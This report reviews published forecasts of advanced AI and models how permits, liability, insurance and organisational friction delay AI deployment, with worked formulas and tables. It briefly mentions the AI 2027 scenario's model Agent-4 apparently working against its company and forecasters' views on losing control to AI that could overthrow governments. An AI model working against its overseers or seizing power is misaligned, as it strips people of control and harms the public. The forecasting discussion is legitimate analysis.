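An AI company needs no licence to put an agent to work on its own research, and no shop, bank or medical board can turn the agent away. The forecasters behind some of the best-known predictions about AI agents expect AI to take over AI research first and most other work to follow quickly, so they have less reason to think about permits and liability than Brin or Musk had. Forecasters who ask when AI will do half of all office work, or change medicine, say more about regulation and slow organisations.

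### The government in *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (2025), is a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, only faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By December it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The five writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

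Officials appear throughout the story. The Defense Department buys more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but its procurement process slows the work. In July 2027 OpenBrain's rivals call for immediate regulation to hold it back, but they are too late because the president already supports the company. In October somebody leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain.

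The government acts mostly through its contract with OpenBrain, which it uses to demand better security, require clearances for staff and create the committee. Nobody sues OpenBrain before the committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, whereas California sued OpenAI in November 2026. "AI 2027" has one ending in which the race continues and another in which development slows, so officials can change the outcome. Before the committee's decision, however, they hardly affect when the next model arrives.

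In AI 2027, some legal delays remain even after superintelligence arrives. In the race ending, new medicines go through the FDA at record speed in 2028, a pace the scenario still calls "excruciatingly slow". Factories face fewer delays because the United States and China create special economic zones where they waive red tape. AI 2027 forecasts that governments will remove legal obstacles where they fear losing an arms race, and keep more of them where a product could harm patients.

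### Later dates from the same authors

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since changed their dates, but the changes concern how fast the technology will improve. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for the superhuman coder by 1.5 years. By November 2026 Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, according to the transcript in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Musk also changed his dates for the technology more than his allowance for regulators.

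Kokotajlo now mentions government action mainly as something that should happen. He told Patel that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". If AI development doesn't slow from its current trajectory, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano wants developers to pause work on better algorithms for the most advanced models until security and alignment are ready.

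Like Ghosn's forecast for driverless cars, Kokotajlo's and Christiano's forecasts for AI agents assume that regulation won't cause delays. Ghosn hoped this assumption would hold, but Kokotajlo and Christiano hope it won't. Their forecasts are hard to score, because if a government slowed the companies, nobody could tell whether the original date was right.

Kokotajlo's group has also written *AI 2040*, a scenario that works through a policy proposal. In it, the United States and China are highly transparent about AI research to avoid a race, according to Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario.

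### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics and evidence that AI is already speeding up the leading labs.

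These dates are for what AI can do. Patel does not think that current systems are close to replacing most workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, so AI can become very good at research while remaining bad at ordinary jobs. That research would then produce better general systems, with as much progress in one year as between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

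Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In such a singularity, AI repeatedly improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Erdil called this difference in estimates probably their biggest disagreement, and it is a technical one that has little to do with the law.

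Even Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But "full automation" is ambiguous in the same way as the survey question about cars being "able to" drive themselves. It could mean that AI is able to do every job, in which case the law doesn't affect the date, or that AI actually does every job, in which case legislators must rewrite the rules on prescribing, legal advice and driving by 2040, including in places that have so far refused to.

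### A separate forecast for the spread of AI

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has since given later dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he forecasts the technology and its spread separately, as Musk did for cars, but gives a range for each. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He then estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs.

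| What Alexander forecasts | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Diffusion gap after AGI | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
| Time from AGI to AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

He based the ten-year estimate on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halved that figure because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage. The gap could be shorter if AI installs itself, since a firm would no longer need to hire an IT department first.

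One co-author of *AI 2027* gives a 50% chance that more than ten years will pass between AI being able to do half of knowledge work and AI actually doing it. He attributes almost all of that probability to regulation, his main reason for expecting a longer gap. His most likely scenario is faster, with AGI in 2031 and AI doing more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s.

Alexander takes some comfort from driverless cars, because he thinks regulation has delayed even Waymo by only about five years. That figure is too high for Phoenix and San Francisco, and possibly too low for New York. A single average doesn't much help a forecaster who needs to know when a particular profession or state will open up to AI agents.

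He also expects AI to succeed in jobs that need no approval, and the evidence from those jobs to win over regulators elsewhere. This worked only partly for Waymo. Its safety record probably helped it keep its permits after the Santa Monica crash, but the opponents who blocked it in New York were worried about drivers' jobs. A better safety record does not answer that objection, and doctors and lawyers could raise it too.

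### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, centre their forecast on slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, two technologies that transformed society but that they still call normal. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, but their argument does not depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it.

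Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the view that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects on society more than capability will. The bottlenecks they list include regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback. In medicine, their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They ask whether testing could be made faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. They also criticise people who defend every existing rule, and cite the resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

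They give no year, so it would be hard to prove them wrong. They also had an interest in bottlenecks seeming important, since they were announcing a new research organisation to study them. But Waymo and Doctronic support their general point that a working product can wait a long time for an institution to change.

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. How much an intelligent applicant can shorten a legal wait depends on who is causing it. Waymo's replies took up only about three weeks of the 198 days that the CPUC spent on the company's last big application, so an AI that wrote perfect answers instantly would have saved at most those three weeks. AI could also shorten the staff review, but only if the commission chose to use it. It could not shorten a period set aside for public objections, or make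 patients in a drug trial recover or relapse sooner.

### The forecasts compared with those for cars

The table uses the categories from the car forecasts and adds one for forecasts that hold only if governments do nothing.

| Treatment of the law | Who and when | Prediction | What might slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the date | Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | The date covers capability only |
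| Left out of the date | Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation, median 2040 | Limits on computing power and data |
| In hand | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence in December 2027 | Regulation comes too late. An oversight committee may slow development |
| An unknown | Alexander, after *AI 2027* | AGI by 2034, then a gap of about ten years, both medians | Regulation causes most of the long delays |
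| An unknown | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 and 2026 | Large effects, over decades | Organisations, professions and regulators |
| Absent by assumption | Christiano, November 2026 | One in three chance of superintelligence within a year | A pause, which Christiano wants |
| Absent by assumption | Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI research automated in 2027, slightly more likely than not | A slowdown, which Kokotajlo wants |

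None of these forecasters treats the law as the only barrier left, as Ghosn did, and none adds a fixed number of years for regulators, as Musk did. Alexander comes closest to Musk, but he gives a range, whereas Musk mostly gave a single number. The forecasters with the nearest dates say the least about permits and liability, partly because they are predicting a different event.

### Why a forecast about laboratories can leave the law out

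Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, once said that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. The car needs government approval, but an AI could destroy the world without anyone's permission. Paul Christiano had expected AI to drive cars and raise economic output well before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligence would arrive before anyone could persuade the government to allow the cars on the road. Robotaxis have since reached 14 American cities, although nobody can yet buy a car that needs no driver.

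Yudkowsky's point is strongest for AI research, because a laboratory can use its own model as soon as its managers agree. Figures that Patel collected suggest that this can happen quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic, concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. By comparison, Waymo needed more than six months just to get the CPUC's permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

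Rules that apply to "deployment" can miss a company's internal use of its own models. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but the agreement covers only release to outsiders. OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house, so the British government does not find out what they can do. OpenAI's reviews do cover use by its own staff, but OpenAI itself decides whether to allow that use.

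By contrast, Doctronic's medical agent needed Utah's agreement before it could renew any prescriptions, and would need another state's permission to work there. A forecast of AI doctors that left out such permissions would be as incomplete as a 2012 forecast of robotaxis that left out permits. Patel's date for AI as good as the best experts in every field is therefore little help in predicting when such an AI could treat patients.

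Progress in the lab may depend partly on AI being used outside it. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and that the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world. On this view, hospitals, courts and factories would have to let AI in before it could become better than people at medicine, law or manufacturing, so every permit that delayed its use would also delay its training. Waymo makes a similar argument for testing cars with nobody at the wheel.

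Patel answers that general learning methods carry over to new fields. Engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for images and much else. That is good evidence that methods can move between fields, but they still need data from the new field. An AI that has read every medical textbook may still need thousands of real consultations to learn what patients leave out. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, even on AI itself, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote for them.

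Laboratories also need chips, electricity and buildings, and a large data centre needs planning permission and a connection to the grid. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 and lists it among the reasons AGI might come late. If local opposition to data centres makes that shortage worse, laws that don't regulate AI will have slowed AI research.

### Friction where no permit is needed

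Most software needs no permit, so software companies show how much organisations slow down their own work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Much more code can lead to few extra releases because coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it is 36% of that work, and people spend the other 64% deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and agreeing to ship it. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77 of the time it used to, so the team can release about 30% more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only about 56% more.

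The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and other explanations are possible. The extra code may be less useful, or each release may contain more code. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller. But permits cannot explain the difference, and a forecaster who expected three times as much code to produce three times as many products would have forecast far too many.

*AI 2027* allows for this kind of friction inside OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. The scenario attributes this to a shortage of computing power for experiments and diminishing returns to coding. It covers organisations outside the laboratory much more briefly, mostly through remarks such as the one about military procurement.

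If AI could manage its own adoption, as Alexander suggests, that might remove part of the remaining 64%. An agent can write, review and test code, and a firm could let an agent approve its own releases. But the firm would still be liable if a release deleted its customers' data, as PocketOS discovered. A firm that cannot insure that loss has a good reason to keep a person approving each release, even when that person is the slowest part of the process.

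## How can a forecast include legal and institutional friction?

Narayanan and Kapoor gave regulation a large role in the spread of AI but named no dates. Alexander also gave it a large role but used one range for every kind of office work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends modelling the barriers in each sector separately. It also recommends involving economists and organisational researchers, because computer scientists dominate AI forecasting. A basic model of this kind needs little more than arithmetic. The inputs in the worked examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

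### Define the event

A forecast that can be checked later specifies the task, the place, the customers and whether a person approves each action. "AI will handle prescriptions by 2030" is too vague to check. A better version is "By the end of 2029, adults in at least ten American states will be able to renew a prescription for a common drug without a doctor approving that renewal." Doctronic's service in Utah did not yet meet this standard seven months after its launch, because doctors were still approving every renewal.

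Published lists of driverless-car laws differ because their compilers define permission differently. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) groups Washington State with Arizona as places where companies certify their own cars. IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) lists Washington as a state that allows only testing. Both can be right, since a company might certify itself in order to test. But a forecast that Washington would "allow driverless cars" by mid-2026 would be correct by the first list and wrong by the second.

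MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* counted 26 states that allowed full deployment in April 2026, while IIHS's July table lists 28 that allow at least some deployment. The 28 include Louisiana, which allows only commercial vehicles, Michigan, which allows only ride-hailing networks, and Virginia, which allows only a pilot of trucks that shield road crews.

### When does the wait begin?

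As with driverless cars, if engineers and legislators work at the same time, the launch comes when the later of the two finishes. If one wait starts only after the other ends, the two add up, as in Musk's 2015 forecast. For example, if an agent works at the start of 2029 and legislators begin a two-year job only after seeing it work, the launch moves to 2031.

Most products face some of each. Legislators can pass a law for a machine that does not exist yet, but an official who reviews safety evidence needs a machine to review. If T is the date the product works, L the date the rules are ready and R the length of the review, then:

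launch = (the later of T and L) + R

If T is the start of 2029, L is in 2028 and the review takes eight months, the launch comes in September 2029. The law then accounts for eight months of delay, regardless of how long the rules took to write.

Uncertainty about the dates adds further delay, because the launch has to wait for both the agent and the rules. Suppose the agent is equally likely to work at the start of 2028, 2029 or 2030, and the rules are equally likely to be ready on each of those dates, independently of the agent. The average date for each is the start of 2029. But both are ready in 2028 in only one case out of nine, and in five cases out of nine at least one isn't ready until 2030. The average launch comes about five months into 2029, so a forecast based only on the two average dates would be about five months too early.

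### What share of places will be open?

An agent that needs permission state by state, or hospital by hospital, will get it in some places before others, and may lose it again. The simplest model has two rates. Each closed place opens at rate a per year, and each open place closes at rate w per year. Statisticians call such rates hazards, meaning the chance per unit of time that something happens to those it has not yet happened to. If S is the share of places that are open, it changes at the rate

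dS/dt = a(1 − S) − wS

and if every place starts closed, the share open after t years is

S(t) = a/(a + w) × (1 − e^(−(a + w)t))

If closed places gain permission at a rate of a = 0.5 per year and open places lose it at a rate of w = 0.1, a closed place waits two years on average and an open one keeps its permission for ten. Starting with every place closed, 58% are open after two years, 79% after five and 83% in the long run. At that long-run level, about eight of the 17 closed places in every 100 open each year, and about eight of the 83 open ones close. A forecaster who treats approval as a single event in effect sets w to zero, which raises the five-year figure from 79% to 92% and the long-run figure to 100%.

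### Evidence for the two rates

The best data on how policies spread across US states come from DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*. They collected 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s and modelled the chance that a state without a given policy adopts it in a given year. The average chance rose from about 3% in the early decades to 5% in the 2010s.

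State laws on driverless cars fit that figure. Nevada passed the first in 2011, and if states without a law adopted one at a steady rate of 5.5% a year, 28 states would have one 15 years later, as in IIHS's table. Leaving out Louisiana, Michigan and Virginia lowers the rate to 4.6%.

DellaVigna and Kim's average is biased upward because they left out policies that fewer than five states adopted. The estimate for driverless cars is probably too low, because a state without a specific law may permit the cars anyway. Ahsan and colleagues, for example, describe Wyoming as leaving them unregulated.

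Permit offices work much faster than legislatures. The CPUC took between 42 and 241 days to decide four of Waymo's applications, with an average of 134 days. That average corresponds to a rate a of about 2.7, roughly 50 times the rate for state laws. A forecaster should therefore check whether an office with the power to approve already exists before estimating anything else.

Medicine lies in between. After an AI system matches human diagnosis in research, getting approval, fitting it into clinics and training doctors often take three to five more years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An average wait of four years gives a = 0.25. But at a constant 0.25, 39% of hospitals would have opened to the system within two years, while the report's range implies that very few do. For a process with a minimum length, such as a clinical trial, a fixed delay followed by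 the curve works better.

The evidence on w depends heavily on what kind of permission it is.

| Kind of permission | Evidence | Rough loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| State policies that narrowly won a referendum | Just under 80% in place after 100 years | 0.2% |
| New federal programmes, first ten years | Yearly chance of changing or ending | 4% to 5% |
| California permits to test with nobody at the wheel | Two of eight holders suspended since May 2021 | 6%, perhaps 11% or more |
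| AI medical devices, first year | Recalls | 3.5% |
| AI medical devices, fourth and fifth years | Recalls | 0.9% |

The first row comes from *How long do policy changes matter*, an economist's summary of a study of more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900. The second is a figure the political scientist Eric Patashnik quoted in an interview for the Niskanen Center. It includes programmes that were changed but not ended, so it overstates how many ended.

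The permit row is based on very few cases. Connected Automated Driving's *Eighth company issued a driverless testing permit in California* (2021) lists the eight holders. The DMV suspended the permit of one of them, the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, six months after granting it (Insurance Journal, *California Halts Pony.Ai's Driverless Testing Permit After Accident*, 2021), and suspended Cruise's in 2023. That makes two losses in about 36 company-years. Neither company is on the list of driverless permits that California DMV (2026) published in November, although Pony.ai may still test with a driver. AutoX and Baidu are missing too. They may have left voluntarily or changed their names, but if officials had withdrawn their permits, the loss rate would be at least 11% a year.

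Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 950 devices that the FDA had cleared. The share without a recall was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five, so the yearly risk of a recall fell by about three quarters. A recall often means a repair, as with Waymo's school-bus software, so the recall rate is an upper limit on the rate of withdrawals. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A forecaster should probably use a higher w for permissions granted on thin evidence, and lower it for those still in force after the first few years.

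The table below puts rates of these sizes into the formula. The rates in the last two rows are rounded from the evidence above.

| Who decides | a | w | Open after 2 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative agent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 58% | 79% | 83% |
| State legislatures | 0.05 | 0.002 | 9% | 22% | 96% |
| An office with a working procedure | 2.7 | 0.06 | 97% | 98% | 98% |

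The 96% for legislatures is too high. In the referendum study, many policies that narrowly failed at first were adopted within the next few years or decades, but the share in place then levelled off and was just under 40% after a century. Some places stay closed permanently, and a constant a cannot reproduce that.

### Places that copy each other

The formula also leaves out the influence that places have on one another's decisions. *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) found substantial evidence that states learned about driverless-car policy from one another, with help from intergovernmental organisations and companies.

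Diffusion models account for places copying one another. The best known is Frank Bass's 1969 model, in which a closed place opens at the rate p + qS, where p is the rate at which places act on their own, q is the strength of imitation, and S is the share of places already open. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, 25% of places are open after five years and 76% after ten. A constant rate of about 14% a year also gives 76% after ten years, but 51% after five. Where imitation is strong, a forecaster who uses a constant rate will therefore overestimate how many places open in the early years. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) applies a related model to firms, with a separate S-shaped curve for each of three waves of AI technology.

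American state laws offer a small test. In June 2013, Branwen's *Regulatory lags for New Technology* counted five states with legislation on driverless cars, two years after Nevada's. Projecting that pace forward at a constant rate would have given 27 such states by July 2026. IIHS lists 36 with rules on testing or deployment, so adoption sped up, as one would expect if states copied each other's laws.

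DellaVigna and Kim found that until the 1990s, a US state was most likely to adopt a policy if its neighbours had. Since 2000, the strongest predictor has been adoption by states controlled by the same party. When they simulated the spread of an imaginary Californian law using estimates from the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West. With estimates from the 2010s, it spread to the Northeast, Oregon and Washington, and Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. If permission for AI doctors became a partisan issue, it might spread quickly through half the country and then stall.

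A federal law could also open every state at once. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) fits a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, to forecast when a policy spreading among the states will become national. The simplest way to include this in a model like the one above is to give a federal law its own yearly chance of passing and set S to 100% if it passes.

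### Weight by market

A count of open places says little about sales unless the places are about the same size. The CPUC decides for all of California, and Wyoming has very few people to drive around. For an agent, the market also divides by task. Suppose 60% of what customers would pay for needs nobody's permission, 30% needs permission and follows the illustrative curve, and 10% stays closed. After two years the open share is

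0.6 + 0.3 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.77

or 77%, and it can never pass 85%.

The 60% deserves the most scrutiny. A shop can close a market by blocking an agent, as Amazon tried to do, even where no law requires a permit. Places can also change category. Ahsan and colleagues sort states into those where ordinary law is enough, such as Georgia and North Carolina, those where a company certifies itself, and those that require a permit. Texas began requiring a permit only after driverless cars were already operating there. The 77% is an upper limit on use, because customers in open markets may not want the agent. Driverless cars could legally operate in about half the states by 2026, but Waymo served only 14 cities.

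### Should you multiply the gates?

An AI agent for hospitals might need three decisions in its favor by 2030: the state permits it, an insurer covers it and the hospital agrees to use it. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If the same evidence would persuade all three parties or none of them, the chance is 80%. If the decisions tend to fail in different circumstances, it could be as low as 40%. A forecaster cannot tell which case applies from the three figures alone.

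A forecast can include legal and institutional friction through conditional estimates. The forecaster estimates how likely the state is to agree, then how likely an insurer is to offer cover if the state has agreed, then how likely the hospital is to accept if both have. If the estimates are 80%, 95% and 95%, the chance of all three is about 72%. Multiplying them is correct provided the forecaster has really imagined a world in which the earlier decisions went well. That is hard, and people who fail at it multiply a series of cautious-looking numbers and get a result near zero.

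*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies a series of estimated probabilities. A reader objected that cheap AI and mass production of chips are strongly correlated, so the true probability must be higher than the product of separate estimates. The writers agreed about the correlation but replied that they had allowed for it, since their 46% for chip production assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and their unconditional estimate would have been much lower. Conditioning each estimate on the earlier steps is the right method, but it doesn't show whether 46% is high enough.

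Correlation between states also widens the range of likely outcomes, even if it leaves the average unchanged. If 50 states each have a 58% chance of being open after two years and decide independently, the number open will usually be between 22 and 36. If they copy each other or react to the same accident, it could easily be 10 or 45. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide after one state suspended its permits, so the wider range is more realistic, and a forecast should give it along with the average.

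### Liability as a price

Liability raises the cost of each task but seldom stops a launch on a particular day, so it fits best in the calculation a firm makes before buying the agent. Suppose an agent saves $4 a task and causes a $20,000 loss once in 10,000 tasks. The expected loss is $2 a task. An insurer adds a loading, a charge on top of expected claims to cover its costs, profit and uncertainty. With a loading of 50%, the premium is $3 a task and the firm keeps $1.

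If the loss comes once in 5,000 tasks, the premium is $6 and the firm loses $2 on every task the agent does unsupervised. The firm breaks even at one loss in 7,500 tasks. A large company that carries its own risk pays no loading and would break even at one in 5,000, so it can start earlier than a small firm using the same software.

The forecaster can convert the price into a delay by assuming a rate of improvement for the agent. If its losses halve every year, an agent that starts at one loss in 5,000 tasks reaches one in 7,500 after about seven months. The insurer will take longer to confirm this, because to be 95% confident that losses are rarer than one in 7,500, it would need to see about 22,500 tasks in a row without one. An agent that has already improved to one loss in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of completing that many without a loss, so the insurer would probably need a much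 longer record that includes a few losses.

Regulating insurance prices can add to the lag. In a 1979 study of car insurance mentioned in Branwen's notes, price changes took 11 months in states that did not regulate rates and 21 months in states that did.

If an insurer excludes AI, there is no premium to include in the calculation, and a small firm is exposed to a loss that could bankrupt it. Liability then acts as a barrier to deployment, not just an added cost. Contracts can also shift part of the loss onto customers or strangers. The firm then bears less than the full cost of the harm the agent causes, so it deploys the agent earlier than it would if it paid for everything.

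### Add supervised operation

A firm that cannot afford to run the agent alone may still be able to run it with a person checking its work. Suppose a check costs $1.50 a task and prevents nine out of ten losses, while the saving, the loss and the loading stay the same.

| How often the agent would cause a loss | Gain per task, unsupervised | Gain per task, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 tasks | −$2.00 | $1.90 |
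| Once in 10,000 | $1.00 | $2.20 |
| Once in 18,000 | $2.33 | $2.33 |
| Once in 50,000 | $3.40 | $2.44 |

At one loss in 10,000 tasks, the agent is already worth running without a checker, but the firm still earns more with one. It has a reason to remove the checker only when losses become rarer than one in 18,000. Supervised use can therefore last well past the date when unsupervised use first becomes profitable, even if no law requires it. But if tired checkers catch only half the losses, the firm loses 50 cents a task with supervision at one loss in 5,000, and neither arrangement is profitable.

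A forecast should therefore treat supervised operation as a separate outcome. Suppose places closed to the agent start allowing supervised use at a rate of 1 a year, and places with supervised use start allowing unsupervised use at a rate of 0.3 a year. Ignoring withdrawals, after two years 14% of places are closed, 59% allow only supervised use and 27% allow the agent to act alone. The two-year forecast is 86% if supervised use counts and 27% if it does not. After five years the shares are 1%, 31% and 68%.

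Researchers who study state laws can estimate such rates from records. Jones and Branton (2021), in *Beyond Logit and Probit*, recommend the Cox model, which compares hazard rates without assuming how they change over time. It can handle competing events, such as a state either allowing supervised use or banning the agent, and repeated events, such as a company winning a permit, losing it and winning it back.

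### "The inputs are guesses"

Many of these inputs are guesses, but a forecaster who leaves the law out is also guessing, by assuming that every place opens at once and none ever closes. To show which guesses matter, the table changes one input at a time in the example of the divided market, which gave 77% after two years.

| Change | Open after 2 years |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Places lose permission twice as fast (w = 0.2) | 76% |
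| Places open half as fast (a = 0.25) | 71% |
| A fifth of the market turns out to need permission after all | 69% |

In a two-year forecast, w matters little, and an afternoon spent finding out which tasks need permission would help more than a week spent refining either rate. Over ten or twenty years, w matters much more because it determines where the curve levels off.

Choosing comparable cases is the other large guess. Reference-class forecasting starts from how long similar things took in the past, then adjusts for what is special about the current case. *The Future of AI Is in the States*, by Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, uses state laws on driverless cars as a guide to how states will treat AI in general. On that comparison, a is about 0.05. But coding assistants, which needed nobody's approval, became widespread among developers within one to four years of release, according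 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An agent that drafts legal contracts resembles a driverless car because a profession restricts who can do the work, but it also resembles a coding assistant because a lawyer can use it quietly. A forecaster can run the model with both rates and report both results.

The records used to estimate the rate *a* are also messy. Mallinson and colleagues rely on a database of driverless-car laws in which Connecticut's entry on commercial policy concerns the transport commissioner's right to enter private property to fix railway and transit services. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) point out that many studies are snapshots of a policy's spread, so an estimate of *a* can depend on the year of the snapshot.

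### "The law will move faster for AI"

Legal friction might delay a technology less than it did in the past. DellaVigna and Kim found that laws now spread faster than they did in the twentieth century. Legislators can also remove a legal obstacle before it affects anyone. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024 and later postponed it to June 2026. With two weeks of the 2026 session left, the law's lead sponsor introduced a rewrite that would no longer require companies using AI to assess its impact, MultiState reported. MultiState attributes the wider loss of momentum for such laws to White House pressure and legal challenges.

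This objection is easy to put into the model. If *a* starts at 0.05 and doubles every two years, 49% of places are open after five years, compared with 22% at a constant rate. It is less clear whether *a* would keep doubling. The recent acceleration in the spread of state laws came from laws that reached 11 to 20 states within ten years, while the share that reached more than 20 did not change. Officials also add rules when a technology spreads, as Texas did, so a forecaster who lets *a* rise should consider letting *w* rise too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disagreement among experts about whether the gap between what AI can do and its use will close quickly. A forecaster can express that disagreement by giving some weight to each version of the model.

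### "A detailed model can hide error"

The most serious objection to a model with a dozen inputs is that its author can reach almost any answer by nudging each input slightly in the same direction. Such a model looks more careful than a single date, and readers seldom check all twelve numbers. Detail also makes a story more convincing without making it more likely, and Underwood's panel shows how easily the uncertainty disappears when somebody turns a set of ranges into one scenario.

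Using few inputs helps, and for many products three are enough: the date the technology works, whether somebody must give permission, and how long permission usually takes. The forecaster can then compare the result with the simplest available record of how long similar products took. If a detailed model predicts that most hospitals will use a diagnostic tool one year after it matches doctors in research, but three to five years is common, the forecaster needs a very good reason for one of the inputs.

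Publishing the parts separately also lets others find the error later, as they can with Musk's two estimates but not with Ghosn's single date.
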